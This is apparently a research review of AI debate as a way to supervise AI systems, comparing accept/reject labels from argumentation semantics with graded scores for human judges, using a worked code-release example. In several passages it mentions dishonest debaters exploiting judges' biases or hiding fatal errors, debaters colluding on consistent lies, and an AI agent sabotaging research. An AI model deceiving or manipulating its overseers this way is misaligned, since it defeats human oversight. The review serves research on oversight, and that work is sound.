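# Evaluating argument graphs for AI debate: accept/reject labels or graded scores for human judges

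## AI debate and the judge's task

AI debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems whose work people cannot easily check. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue over a question in front of a human judge, who decides which one wins. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed it as a training method in *AI safety via debate*, arguing that a system rewarded for winning debates ought to learn to give answers that survive criticism. Researchers in the separate field of formal argumentation represent a dispute as a graph and apply a rule that computes which of its arguments hold up. A judge could see the result beside the transcript, with each argument either marked as accepted, rejected or undecided, or given a number between 0 and 1. It is unclear which of these would help a person judge better, or whether either would.

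### The 2018 proposal

In the simplest version of the game, both debaters see the same question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. The judge then reads the exchange and picks the winner, under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." The game is zero-sum, so neither debater has a reason to leave the other's weak statements unchallenged.

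Irving and colleagues illustrate this with a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one side has no reply that could change the judge's mind. The judge never needs to know every destination or every consideration, only to see whether the latest reply answers the one before it.

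The proposal rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that is true, the best strategy for both debaters is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. The proposal presents this claim as an empirical question that has to be tested in a given setting.

The second hope is that judging a debate is much easier than answering the question. The 2018 paper illustrates this with an analogy from complexity theory. It replaces the judge with a procedure H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Alone, H can answer a question q only if q is in P, the class of easy problems. If one system supplies an answer x for H to check, the condition becomes ∃x H(q, x), which corresponds to the class NP. If a second system looks for an objection y, the condition becomes ∃x ∀y H(q, x,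 y), meaning that there is an answer H approves whatever the objection. Each further turn adds another quantifier. With polynomially many turns, perfect play can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

Counting primes shows how such a weak judge can do this. Suppose the question is how many primes are below some very large number. Alice states a count for the whole range and a count for its lower half, which together determine her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is also wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add and subtract the counts, then check whether that number is prime.

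Irving and colleagues rightly call these arguments only analogies, since the judge H never loses track of the debate or is swayed by clever phrasing. Their experiment also provides little evidence about how people judge arguments, because its judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. The classifier identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random and 88.9% of the time when two opposing debaters chose them.

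*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to keep an AI research agent from sabotaging its company's work. One of its four main claims is that good performance in the debate game implies that the system is mostly honest. If a bad argument can sway the judge, training would reward that argument, which would directly undermine the claim.

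### What a transcript asks of a judge

A judge who reads a debate as plain text has to pick out the claims, work out which reply answers which, and remember whether an early objection still stands by the end. *Glassbox* (Nowak, Bickov and colleagues, 2026) describes the same burden for people who read a language model's written reasoning, who must identify the claims and reconstruct how they relate before they can verify anything. The task is harder in a debate because two authors want the judge to reconstruct the argument differently.

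Irving and colleagues anticipated part of this problem in their 2018 paper, which imagines a debate of 100 statements in which the judge can follow only three at a time. In theory, such a judge is still good enough, just as an amateur can referee a game of Go by checking each move against the rules and reading the final score. In practice, they write, people judging under this limit may make more mistakes. They also expect that if a debater makes one moving point and one misleading point, and the opponent exposes the misleading one, the judge may still believe the moving one, even though the debater should lose under the rules.

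*Debate update*, a follow-up to later tests with human debaters and judges, reports that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. The honest debater may know that something is wrong but be unable to show the judge a specific flaw briefly.

Experimenters keep debates short. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, told debaters to stay within 100 words a turn, for three turns each, to hold human judges' attention. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, used six turns in total, made participants spend a minimum time on each, and excluded anyone who read faster than 400 words a minute.

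Liu and colleagues had 369 people each judge one short debate about a detective story with a known culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a style meant to exploit a bias, such as needless jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The evidence in the story stayed the same, yet verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the side with the manipulated style, and only 30% of participants could say which side that was. Speaking order also affected how often judges were right. Liu and colleagues suggest remedies that include checklists and asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments before they decide. An argument graph with computed results would do some of this work for judges, at least in tracking the replies.

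Length alone may not make debates hard to judge. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) includes feedback from 16 of its 21 human judges. Of these, 56% found longer arguments easier to judge, 44% thought more than three rounds would be useful, and 81% said they relied mainly on quotations from the source text. The sample is small, but the answers fit the view that judges want more material to check and struggle to keep it in order.

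An argument graph cannot supply knowledge that the judge lacks. *NYU code debates update postmortem* describes an attempt to have people with no programming experience use debates between language models to decide which of two outputs a piece of code would produce. The project ran two pilots and then dropped the design. A graph of which arguments attacked which would have shown those judges what claims were in dispute, but not what the code did.

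### Arguments as a graph

In an argument graph, each node is an argument, and arrows show how the arguments relate. An attack is an arrow from an argument to one it counts against, for instance by contradicting its conclusion or one of its premises. A support is an arrow from an argument to one it favours; some graphs have only attacks. The root claim is the node that states the answer under debate, and the purpose of evaluating the graph is to assess this claim in light of the other arguments.

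Some graphs also give each argument a base score, a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how credible the argument is before anyone considers its attackers and supporters. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026), a web application, gets this score by asking a language model directly, and users who disagree can change it with a slider. The application limits its graphs to two layers of arguments below the root claim to avoid overloading users.

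A small dispute about software will serve as the standing example. A judge has to decide whether a team should release a change to its code. One debater says yes and the other says no, and between them they produce five arguments:

| Argument | Text | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| c (root claim) | "this code change is safe to release" | none |
| a | "it fails the load test" | c |
| b | "the load test was misconfigured" | a |
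| d | "a trace shows passwords reaching the log" | c and e |
| e | "a second trace shows none do" | d |

A load test checks how a program behaves under heavy use, and a trace records what the program did while it ran. The example contains no supports in the technical sense. Arguments b and e each help the root claim by attacking an objection to c. If a debater had added that the change ran for a week on a test server without faults, that argument would support c.

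The objection about the load test is a chain, since b attacks a and nothing attacks b. The objection about passwords ends in a standoff, since d and e attack each other and no other argument attacks either of them.

This is already messier than the debates Irving and colleagues had in mind. They describe all possible arguments on a question as a tree, and a debate between perfect players as a single path through it, which is why the debate can be short. A debater who switches to another line of argument concedes the first. By that standard, the chain from c to a to b is a proper debate, and an opponent who then turned to the passwords would already have lost. A perfect opponent would have opened with the stronger objection.

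But real debaters do not play perfectly, and a release decision depends on both performance and security. The 2018 paper accepts that many judgements require people to combine separate lines of evidence. It suggests that one debater summarise the evidence and the other challenge any part of the summary, but leaves open whether this gives the right result in general. An argument graph shows both lines of evidence, and a computed result combines them by a fixed rule. A graph would add little to a debate that followed a single path to its end.

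### Two kinds of computed result

A semantics is a rule for evaluating the arguments in an argument graph. An extension-based semantics looks for extensions, which are sets of arguments that a reasonable person could accept together. No member of an extension attacks another, and the set attacks whatever attacks its members. These sets determine whether each argument is labelled accepted, rejected or undecided. *Rashomon Memory* (2026), which describes a memory system for AI agents, uses a cautious rule of this type. The rule accepts any argument that nothing attacks, rejects any argument that an accepted one attacks, and leaves arguments that only attack each other undecided. Applied to the code change, such a rule rejects the load test argument but leaves c undecided because of the passwords. The labels are useful to a judge because they show which objections still stand, though not by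 how much.

A gradual semantics assigns each argument a number called its degree. The calculation typically starts from the arguments' base scores and adjusts them, so that attackers lower an argument's degree and supporters raise it, with stronger ones having more effect. The base score is the input and the degree is the output, but they are easy to confuse because both lie between 0 and 1. In a demonstration by Nowak and colleagues, a user deciding whether to accept another request to review a paper raises the confidence of one argument from 0.60 to 0.90, and the degree of the root claim increases from 40% to 52%. A degree can reflect a small change that would leave every label the same. However, it looks like a probability, and the calculation doesn't guarantee that it is one.

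The 2018 paper has hints of both accept/reject labels and graded scores. Its judge normally returns a win or a loss. For arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence, however, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if the debater who made it overstated their confidence in it. These confidences would make natural base scores. Irving and colleagues also consider letting the judge give a score on a scale instead of a win, but say it is unclear how to ask people for such scores.

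### Formal argumentation and alignment

The idea that formal argumentation could help with alignment, or making AI systems act in keeping with human values, predates the 2018 paper. Modgil's 2017 paper *Dialogical Scaffolding for Human and Artificial Agent Reasoning* started from the psychologists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber's theory that human reasoning evolved for producing and assessing arguments with other people. On their account, people who reason alone tend to collect support for what they already believe, and they do better in discussion, provided that everyone wants to reach the truth. Modgil proposed software that would tell students in a discussion who is currently winning and which statements they must answer to change that. Computed labels would give the judge of an AI debate similar information.

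Modgil had another reason for wanting people and machines to argue together. An AI system that learns values by watching people will observe people who do not always behave well and are often unsure what is right, especially when a technology is new. Exchanging arguments would let people and machines work together on the question of what is right.

Bezou-Vrakatseli, Cocarascu and Modgil (2024), in *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment*, extended the programme to language models. In one of their examples, an assistant offers a traveller Dubai or Miami and asks why the traveller prefers Miami. The traveller objects to labour practices in Dubai, and the assistant can take this into account next time. Bezou-Vrakatseli et al. want research to move from persuasion, where each party tries to win, to inquiry, where the parties build arguments jointly and may even attack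 their own. They regard zero-sum persuasion as plainly unsuitable for that purpose.

Inquiry, in which participants share an aim, differs from AI debate, which is zero-sum by design. Much of the disagreement between the two approaches is about whether participants can be trusted. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues think it reasonable, given the shared aim, to assume that participants are honest and put forward every argument the rules allow. A judge supervising a powerful AI system cannot assume this, because the system's honesty is in doubt. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honest conduct but argued that this would make matters worse, because without a prior definition of honesty to check against, the two could agree on a consistent set of lies. Inquiry seems the better model for a person working with an assistant they already have grounds to trust. Argument graphs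 can be used for either purpose, because they represent an attack the same way whatever the motive of the party making it.

Eight searches of arXiv and the wider web, up to December 2026, found no experiment in which human judges of AI debates saw computed labels or degrees. The judges in the studies by Liu and colleagues and by Carro and colleagues read text. Those in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) could also question the debaters over three rounds.

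The closest studies use AI judges. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) gave a language model acceptance labels or credibility scores before it decided, and *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* (2025) compared language models' rankings of arguments with rankings by computed degree. The systems of Dejl and colleagues and of Nowak and colleagues show degrees to people, but neither paper reports a test of whether this improves users' judgments. Nowak and colleagues plan to study whether their maps help people detect errors that the experimenters have planted.

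## Turning a debate into an argument graph

A debate transcript must be turned into nodes and arrows before a semantics can evaluate it. In most recent systems, a language model does this, either by extracting the graph from what the debaters said or by writing its own arguments about the question. A generated graph is easier to build because the program sets its shape in advance, but it is not a record of the debate.

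### Extracting the graph from a transcript

*LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) divides extraction into four tasks. A program cuts the text into units and classifies each one, for instance as a claim or a premise. It then decides which pairs of units are related and labels each relation as attack or support.

The example is a short debate on climate policy. The greens argue that a carbon tax reduces emissions, the conservatives reply that it raises costs for households and firms, and the greens add that the revenue could pay for renewable energy. In the resulting graph, the argument about costs attacks the argument about emissions. This attack is debatable because a tax can reduce emissions and raise costs at the same time, so the conservatives have given a reason against the tax without contradicting the greens' claim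 about emissions.

The code change raises a similar difficulty. Argument b, that the load test was misconfigured, is compatible with a, that the code failed the test. But if b is true, the failure doesn't show that the code is unsafe. Argumentation theorists call this kind of objection an undercut, and they call an objection that contradicts the statement itself a rebuttal. *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining* (Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who sees a wet lawn and concludes that it rained. The reply that the lawn is dry is a rebuttal, and the reply that the sprinkler ran overnight is an undercut. A program that looks only for contradictions would miss both the sprinkler reply and b.

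Pirozelli and colleagues' system works down from the conclusion. A language model lists the statements that contribute to the argument, merges those that repeat each other, and rewrites them so that each makes sense on its own. It then identifies the main conclusion, finds the statements that support or attack it, and repeats the search for each of those statements. Optional steps add the speaker's unstated premises and distinguish undercuts from rebuttals.

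The system does not allow cycles, because a conclusion should not help support its own premises. This makes sense for supports, but it also prevents two arguments from attacking each other. In the code example, once the program has recorded that e attacks d, it cannot record that d attacks e. Nothing then attacks e, so e defeats d, b defeats a, and the root claim is accepted, although the two traces merely conflict.

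Other conventions settle the standoff differently. In *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026), an argument can attack or support only arguments that came before it. The second trace comes after the first, so the root claim is again accepted, but under this rule a debater could win a standoff by speaking last. In one of the methods in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, when two pieces of evidence contradict each other, the more credible one attacks the other, and neither attacks if they are equally credible. If the two traces were equally credible, nothing would attack d, and d would defeat the root claim. Each convention has a rationale, but a judge who saw only the final label would not know that it depended on the choice of convention.

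Long debates also contain many pairs to label. The parliamentary debates have between 107 and 198 arguments each, so comparing every argument with all earlier ones means labeling about 5,700 pairs for the shortest debate and 19,500 for the longest. To test how well models label such pairs, the researchers had three people with expertise in EU politics label 481 of them.

Models recognise attacks less accurately than supports. In *From Argument Components to Graphs*, Bąba and Chudziak (2026) had Gemini 2.5 models label pairs of statements from persuasive essays as support, attack or no relation. Their best method had two AI debaters argue over the label when the first guess was uncertain, which happened for 14% of pairs. Its F1 score, which combines the share of real relations found with the share of reported relations that are real, was 0.630 for supports and 0.427 for attacks. Debating every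 pair lowered the score for attacks to 0.378.

These figures may not carry over to AI debate. The test contained only 42 attacks among 2,407 pairs, since essay writers seldom attack their own position, and newer models may do better. But the test compared only statements within the same paragraph, whereas a debater's reply usually appears in a different turn from its target. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2026), which covers models up to GPT-5.2, still treats how well models match human annotators as an open question. Human annotators can agree fairly well with each other on suitable material. For the debate graphs used in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, their agreement exceeded 0.7 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

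### How one edge changes the result

The cautious rule that leaves the root claim c undecided is called the grounded rule. It also accepts an argument once it has rejected all of that argument's attackers. The full graph of the code change has five attacks, and the table shows what happens to c if a program misses one of them.

| Missing attack | Label of c | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| None | undecided | b defeats a, but d and e attack each other |
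| b on a | rejected | nothing attacks a, so a defeats c |
| e on d | rejected | nothing attacks d, so d defeats c |
| d on e | accepted | e defeats d, and b defeats a |
| d on c | accepted | only a attacks c, and b defeats a |
| a on c | undecided | d still attacks c, and e still attacks d |

Four of the five omissions change the label. The loss of b's attack on a is especially hard to notice, because b stays in the graph and is accepted. A judge would see that a and b are accepted and c is rejected, but not that a debater had answered the objection about the load test.

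Mislabelling the relation is no better than missing it. If the program records b as a support for a, a rule that counts only attacks still rejects c. Under a gradual semantics, b's support would raise the degree of a, and so lower the degree of c further than if b were absent.

### Generating the graph from the claim

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, begin with a single claim and no transcript. Their method has four steps:

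1. A language model writes one short argument for the claim and one against it, which makes a graph of depth 1 with three nodes. For depth 2, it also writes an argument for and an argument against each of those two, which makes seven. The prompt lets the model decline if it has no convincing argument to offer.
2. The model gives each argument a base score by stating how confident it is, from 0% to 100%, that the argument is valid and bears on its target. The claim itself gets either a neutral 0.5 or a score from the model.
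3. A gradual semantics called DF-QuAD computes the degree of the claim.
4. The program answers "true" if this degree is above 0.5 and "false" otherwise.

One of their claims is that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The supporting argument has a base score of 0.85, the attacking argument has 0.70, and the claim ends with a degree of 0.75. When a claim has one argument on each side and the support is stronger, DF-QuAD raises the claim's score by a fraction of its distance from 1. That fraction is the difference between the two arguments' scores, here 0.15. A claim that began at 0.5 would have reached only 0.575. To end at 0.75, this claim must have begun at about 0.71, so the model's initial confidence contributed far more than the two arguments did.

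Freedman and colleagues tested the method on three sets of 500 claims with known answers. It was about as accurate as asking the model directly. On claims about common misconceptions, GPT-4o mini was right 81% of the time with the graph, 78% when asked directly and 79% when it reasoned step by step first. On medical claims, the larger GPT-4o was slightly more accurate without the graph (85%) than with it (83%).

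The case for the method is therefore that people can see what produced the answer and change it. In one example, an objection with a base score of 0.9 rests on a fallacy. Lowering the score to 0.5 changes the answer from "false" to "true", the correct answer. Freedman and colleagues prove that, under DF-QuAD, raising the base score of an argument that favours the claim can never lower the claim's degree. This makes the effect of corrections predictable, but a mistaken user can push the answer the wrong way just as reliably.

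The method has a more basic drawback for AI debate, because the graph contains the model's arguments rather than the debaters'. A judge who relied on it would in effect be consulting a third AI system. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* describes a compromise in which each speaker has an AI agent that receives the transcript, with that speaker's statements in order. Each agent first writes one argument for or against the root claim. In the next round, it writes one supporting and one attacking argument, each of which can target any first-round argument. The agents may also draw on the model's general knowledge, so the graph can still contain points that no debater made.

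### Merging several models or training one

A single model may overlook arguments and rate its own too highly. *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems by having several small models each build a tree for the same claim. Each model can write up to three arguments under each node and choose which side they take, so a one-sided question need not produce a balanced graph. A program then merges the trees, either keeping every argument or combining those with similar meanings. A separate model, GPT-4o mini, sets the base scores by choosing from seven verbal labels, each of which corresponds to a fixed number.

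When GPT-4o mini also scored the claim itself, the best versions of MArgE reached 83.7% accuracy on the misconception claims, compared with 80.2% for GPT-4o mini alone. On medical claims they were less accurate than GPT-4o mini, at 73.3% compared with 76.0%. Combining similar arguments lowered accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points on average.

Ng and colleagues also compared MArgE with debates between two of the small models, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. The debates were sometimes more accurate, but their results depended heavily on which model defended the truth. For one pair of models on the misconception claims, accuracy ranged from 60.6% to 83.8% depending on which model took which role and which spoke first. MArgE scored about 82% with the same pair. A fixed rule for combining arguments seems less affected by differences in debating skill than an AI judge is, but this comparison doesn't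 show whether the same is true for human judges.

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, train the models that write and score the arguments. Their graphs have a single layer with any number of arguments, and the claim always starts at 0.5. The claim counts as false if its degree is at most 1/3, true if it is at least 2/3, and uncertain otherwise.

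To train the scorer, they run DF-QuAD on its scores and adjust the scorer to reduce the squared error between the claim's degree and a target of 1 for true, 0 for false and 0.5 for uncertain. They can do this because DF-QuAD is differentiable, so a program can calculate how a small change in each base score would affect the degree. They train the argument writer by reinforcement learning, with the highest reward when the degree falls in the correct range.

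On 750 claims, accuracy was 55.5% when every argument had a base score of 0.5 and 58.5% when the untrained model supplied the scores. The best trained scorer raised it to 67.7%. Training the argument writer helped much less. Accuracy was 59.1% with the trained writer and untrained scores, and combining the trained writer with the best scorer slightly reduced accuracy compared with using that scorer alone. When asked about the claims directly, the model answered 63.5% correctly before training and 65.9% after ordinary training on the answers.

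The most accurate scorer was worse than the untrained model at ranking individual arguments by strength. A further test in the 2026 paper compares base scores with an intended ranking from strong to weak. The untrained model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.878 with that ranking, compared with 0.709 for the most accurate trained scorer. Extra training on ranking and consistency raised the trained scorer's correlation to 0.921 but cut its accuracy on the 750 claims to 58.4%. A judge would naturally read a base score as a measure of an argument's strength, but a scorer trained only to reach correct verdicts may not provide that.

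### Where base scores come from

The simplest choice is to give every argument the same base score, as *Can LLMs Judge Debates?* does with 0.5. The degrees then depend only on the arrows, and nobody has to justify a different score for each argument. But a careless remark starts with the same score as a documented finding.

Most systems instead ask a model how confident it is. Alfano and colleagues adjust the stated figure using the probabilities the model gave to the words it produced. *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models* (Zhou, Dejl and colleagues, 2025) uses the 2024 design of Freedman and colleagues to compare direct questioning with three more elaborate methods. The three methods each generate ten versions of an argument and measure how much they vary. Semantic entropy groups versions with the same meaning and calculates how widely they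 are spread over the groups. Eccentricity and LUQ use a second model to estimate whether one version implies another, and LUQ also takes into account whether they contradict each other.

Direct questioning gave the highest accuracy in 25 of 36 combinations of model, dataset and settings, and was never significantly worse than the best method. LUQ came first in 10, including one tie. Zhou and colleagues suggest that LUQ came first less often because consistency is hard to measure in long and contentious texts. Another, simpler reason may be that there can be many different good arguments for a true claim, so variety among them need not indicate doubt.

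In this comparison, Zhou and colleagues used small models and ran each combination only once. The elaborate methods also needed an extra step to convert their results to a scale from 0 to 1, which may have put them at a disadvantage. The researchers had correct answers only for the claims, not for the arguments, so their results show which base scores led to better verdicts but not whether an argument with a score of 0.8 deserved it.

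In several of these systems, the root claim's base score has the most influence. In MArgE, replacing a neutral 0.5 with a score from GPT-4o mini raised accuracy by 13.3 percentage points on average. In *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, a model that had read the entire debate supplied the score, and accuracy across six debate datasets rose from 74.75% to 78.41%. The same model reached 76.99% without any graph, so the graph added about 1.4 points.

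This matters more in AI debate than in fact-checking because the judge's task is to check AI systems' opinions. If the root claim's base score is a model's own answer to the question, the degree partly repeats such an opinion. Starting the root claim at 0.5 avoids the problem but reduces accuracy somewhat. The judge could also supply the scores.

### Asking a person for base scores

Oren and Yun (2025) say in *Eliciting Rational Initial Weights in Gradual Argumentation* that people find it hard to give an argument an exact number. People also confuse an argument's base score with its degree, because they find it hard to set aside replies they have already read. Oren and Yun offer this as an observation and do not measure how common it is.

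The effect of the confusion is easy to calculate. In one of the gradual semantics they use, the weighted h-categorizer, an argument's degree is its base score divided by 1 plus the sum of its attackers' degrees:

degree(x) = base score(x) / (1 + sum of the degrees of x's attackers)

Suppose argument a is that the code failed the load test, and argument b is that the test was misconfigured. A judge gives b a score of 0.8 and then, with b in mind, gives a a score of 0.4. If the judge means 0.4 as the degree of a, its base score must be 0.4 × 1.8 = 0.72. If the program instead treats 0.4 as the base score, it computes a degree of 0.4 / 1.8, or about 0.22, because it discounts a for b after the judge has already done so.

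Oren and Yun therefore ask for degrees and work backwards to the base scores. The judge gives a range for each argument instead of a single number, and the program checks whether any base scores between 0 and 1 could produce degrees within those ranges. If the judge places b between 0.8 and 1, the degree of a cannot exceed 1 / 1.8, or about 0.56. Only part of a range of 0.3 to 0.7 for a is then possible, so the program lowers the upper limit to 0.56. A range of 0.6 to 0.8 is impossible, so the program looks for a small reduction in the lower limits that would make the ranges consistent. Once the judge is satisfied with the ranges, the program can pick base scores that fit them.

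Oren and Yun call impossible ranges irrational, but they are irrational only relative to the chosen formula. A judge might believe that the test was misconfigured and still give a degree of 0.6 because they think the fault was too minor to explain the failure. The formula cannot represent an attack that is true but weak. The method also covers only attacks, and Oren and Yun tested it on randomly generated graphs of 4 to 14 arguments, not on people. The method would avoid the double discount in the example, but there is no evidence yet that judges would find ranges of degrees easier to give.

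### Checking the finished graph

Developers often ask a second language model to review a graph before using it. *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (Bąba and Chudziak, 2026) compared such a reviewer with an ordinary program that applies exact rules. The researchers started with human-drawn graphs of 112 short texts and made 404 copies of the graphs, each with one structural defect. The defect was a missing field, a duplicate identifier, a reference to something that did not exist, or claims that support each other in a loop.

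The AI reviewer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, examined each graph three times. It caught 96% to 100% of defects, depending on their type, in at least one of the three attempts. But it objected to the structure of 11 of the 112 correct graphs, and its verdict on 6.2% of the correct graphs changed between identical requests. The exact program found every defect, raised no false objections and took about a millisecond, while the reviewer took nearly three seconds. These graphs had at most ten nodes, and other research has found that language models become less reliable as graphs grow.

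The reviewer raised false objections more often in graphs with undercuts (13.8%) than in graphs without them (5.6%). It sometimes mistook a premise that blocks an argument for one that supports it. The same mistake would show b as supporting a instead of attacking it.

Bąba and Chudziak recommend running exact checks on every graph and leaving the AI reviewer to assess whether the graph matches the text. Exact checks cannot assess this, because a graph missing b's attack on a is still well formed and would pass. They also propose flagging any graph whose main claim comes out undecided or rejected. This makes sense for an essay, whose author presumably meant to defend the claim, but in an AI debate either result may be correct.

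The debaters could check the arrows. Each has a reason to point out a missing attack on the other's argument, and a dispute over an arrow gives the judge a narrower question than the original one. In the code example, the judge would have to decide whether the claim that the test was misconfigured answers the objection that the code failed it. That still requires judgement, and people don't all interpret the same attack the same way.

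## Accepted, rejected or undecided: the discrete output

Most extension-based semantics go back to a 1995 paper by the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung, who ignored the content of arguments and evaluated them only by which ones attack which. Dung's graphs contain attacks but no supports. *An introduction to argumentation semantics* (Baroni, Caminada and Giacomin, 2011) surveys his semantics and several later ones.

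### Positions that hold together

A set of arguments is conflict-free if no member attacks another member or itself. In the code change example, {b, c, e} is conflict-free. Someone who holds this position believes that the load test was misconfigured, that no passwords reach the log, and that the change is safe. The set {c, d} is not conflict-free, because d is the argument that passwords do reach the log.

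A position should also have an answer to every objection. A set S defends an argument x if, for every argument y that attacks x, some member of S attacks y. An argument may belong to the set that defends it, so d can defend itself against e by attacking e. A set is admissible if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. Dung's four kinds of extension add further requirements.

| Kind of set | Requirement | Sets in the code change |
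|---|---|---|
| Conflict-free | no member attacks a member | 13 sets, including {a, d} and {b, c, e} |
| Admissible | conflict-free, and defends all its members | the empty set, {b}, {d}, {e}, {b, d}, {b, e}, {b, c, e} |
| Complete extension | admissible, and contains every argument it defends | {b}, {b, d}, {b, c, e} |
| Grounded extension | the smallest complete extension | {b} |
| Preferred extension | a complete extension that no other complete extension contains | {b, d}, {b, c, e} |
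| Stable extension | conflict-free, and attacks every argument outside it | {b, d}, {b, c, e} |

The set {a, d} is conflict-free but not admissible, because b attacks a and nothing attacks b. The set {b, e} is admissible but not complete. It defends c, because b attacks a and e attacks d, and a complete extension must include every argument it defends. Baroni and colleagues explain that, under completeness, a person may leave an argument undecided only if they lack sufficient grounds either to accept or to reject it.

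A graph without cycles of attacks has exactly one complete extension, which is also grounded, preferred and stable. The choice among these semantics therefore matters only when attacks form a cycle, as those between d and e do. Some conventions for drawing arrows would remove that cycle, and all four semantics would then give the same result for the code change.

### The grounded procedure

A program can find the grounded extension without listing any other sets:

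1. Accept every argument that nothing attacks.
2. Reject every argument that an accepted argument attacks.
3. Accept every remaining argument whose attackers all have the label "rejected".
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a round changes nothing.
5. Label all remaining arguments "undecided".

In the code change, the program accepts b and rejects a. It cannot accept c, because d also attacks c and has no label yet. It cannot label d or e either, because each one's label depends on the other's. The program therefore leaves c, d and e undecided.

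If d did not attack e, the program would accept c, because b and e would defeat c's attackers, a and d. Argumentation theorists call this return to acceptance "reinstatement".

In mathematical terms, let Γ(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. The procedure starts from the empty set and applies Γ repeatedly:

E₀ = ∅, Eₖ₊₁ = Γ(Eₖ)

The sequence stops when Eₖ₊₁ = Eₖ. Here Γ(∅) = {b} and Γ({b}) = {b}, so the grounded extension is {b}. Adding members to a set never reduces what it defends, so the sequence never shrinks and stops after at most as many rounds as there are arguments. For the same reason, every complete extension contains the grounded extension. Both preferred extensions therefore contain b, so a judge who accepts only b accepts nothing that either of them excludes.

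Baroni and colleagues also give an equivalent definition of complete extensions that uses labels instead of sets. An argument is accepted exactly when all its attackers are rejected, and rejected exactly when at least one attacker is accepted. Every other argument is undecided. Each way of labelling the graph that obeys these rules corresponds to one complete extension, whose members are the accepted arguments. The code change has three such labellings:

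| Argument | Grounded extension {b} | Preferred extension {b, d} | Preferred extension {b, c, e} |
|---|---|---|---|
| a: "it fails the load test" | rejected | rejected | rejected |
| b: "the load test was misconfigured" | accepted | accepted | accepted |
| c: "this code change is safe to release" | undecided | rejected | accepted |
| d: "a trace shows passwords reaching the log" | undecided | accepted | rejected |
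| e: "a second trace shows none do" | undecided | rejected | accepted |

### What each report tells the judge

The judge learns from the grounded labels that the load test is no longer a reason against release and that the remaining dispute is about passwords. The two preferred extensions also show how the decision depends on that dispute. The change is unsafe if the judge trusts the first trace and safe if they trust the second. The judge could then ask the debaters why the traces differ.

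A program can condense several extensions into one result for each argument. An argument is sceptically accepted if every extension contains it, and credulously accepted if at least one does. Under preferred semantics, b is sceptically accepted, while c, d and e are only credulously accepted.

Either summary can mislead a judge who sees nothing else. Both c and d are credulously accepted, although no extension contains both. Neither a nor c is sceptically accepted, although one of the two extensions contains c and neither contains a. Baroni and colleagues describe a more informative summary that lists every label an argument receives across the extensions. There are seven possible lists, from "accepted" alone to all three labels. Under preferred semantics, a is always rejected, and c is accepted in one extension and rejected in the other. Each argument's list would fit beside it on a screen,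 but the lists would not show that every extension containing c or e contains both.

Some summary is necessary because the number of extensions grows quickly. Ten separate standoffs like the one between the traces would produce 2¹⁰, or 1,024, preferred extensions, more than any judge would read even if they took no time to compute.

The grounded procedure always gives a single answer. This is one reason *Beyond Natural Language* (2026), which describes a formal language for AI agents doing science, uses it by default. If a claim's only support comes from arguments in an unresolved cycle of attacks, the system reports the claim as contested. But a single answer may be uninformative. If every argument in a graph has an attacker, the procedure has nowhere to start and leaves the whole graph undecided. Two debaters who contradict each other on every point could produce such a graph.

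The grounded labels can also leave a claim undecided when every preferred extension accepts it. Baroni and colleagues show this with a four-argument graph, which a small change to the load test dispute reproduces. Suppose one engineer says the test ran on an old version of the code, and another says it ran on the right version with the wrong settings. The two explanations attack each other, and each attacks a. If the passwords are not in dispute, each preferred extension accepts one explanation, rejects a and accepts c. The grounded labels leave all four arguments undecided because the graph gives no basis for choosing between the explanations. The preferred result is more useful to a judge who only has to decide whether to release the code, provided one of the explanations is true.

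### Reasons for each label

The main reason to use labels is that they can be explained. Baroni and colleagues start from the principle that anyone who accepts or rejects an argument should be able to explain why by pointing to the arguments connected to it. If a judge asks why a is rejected, the program can point to b. If c were accepted, the program could name an accepted argument that defeats each of its attackers. Under grounded semantics, every such explanation ends in arguments that nothing attacks, so the judge can see which unchallenged points the result depends on.

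An extension also has to be consistent as a whole. A judge who reads a transcript might believe the engineer who found the passwords and still agree that the change is safe, without noticing the conflict. No extension of the graph contains both claims. A reviewer can check each position by following the arrows, without knowing how a formula combines numbers.

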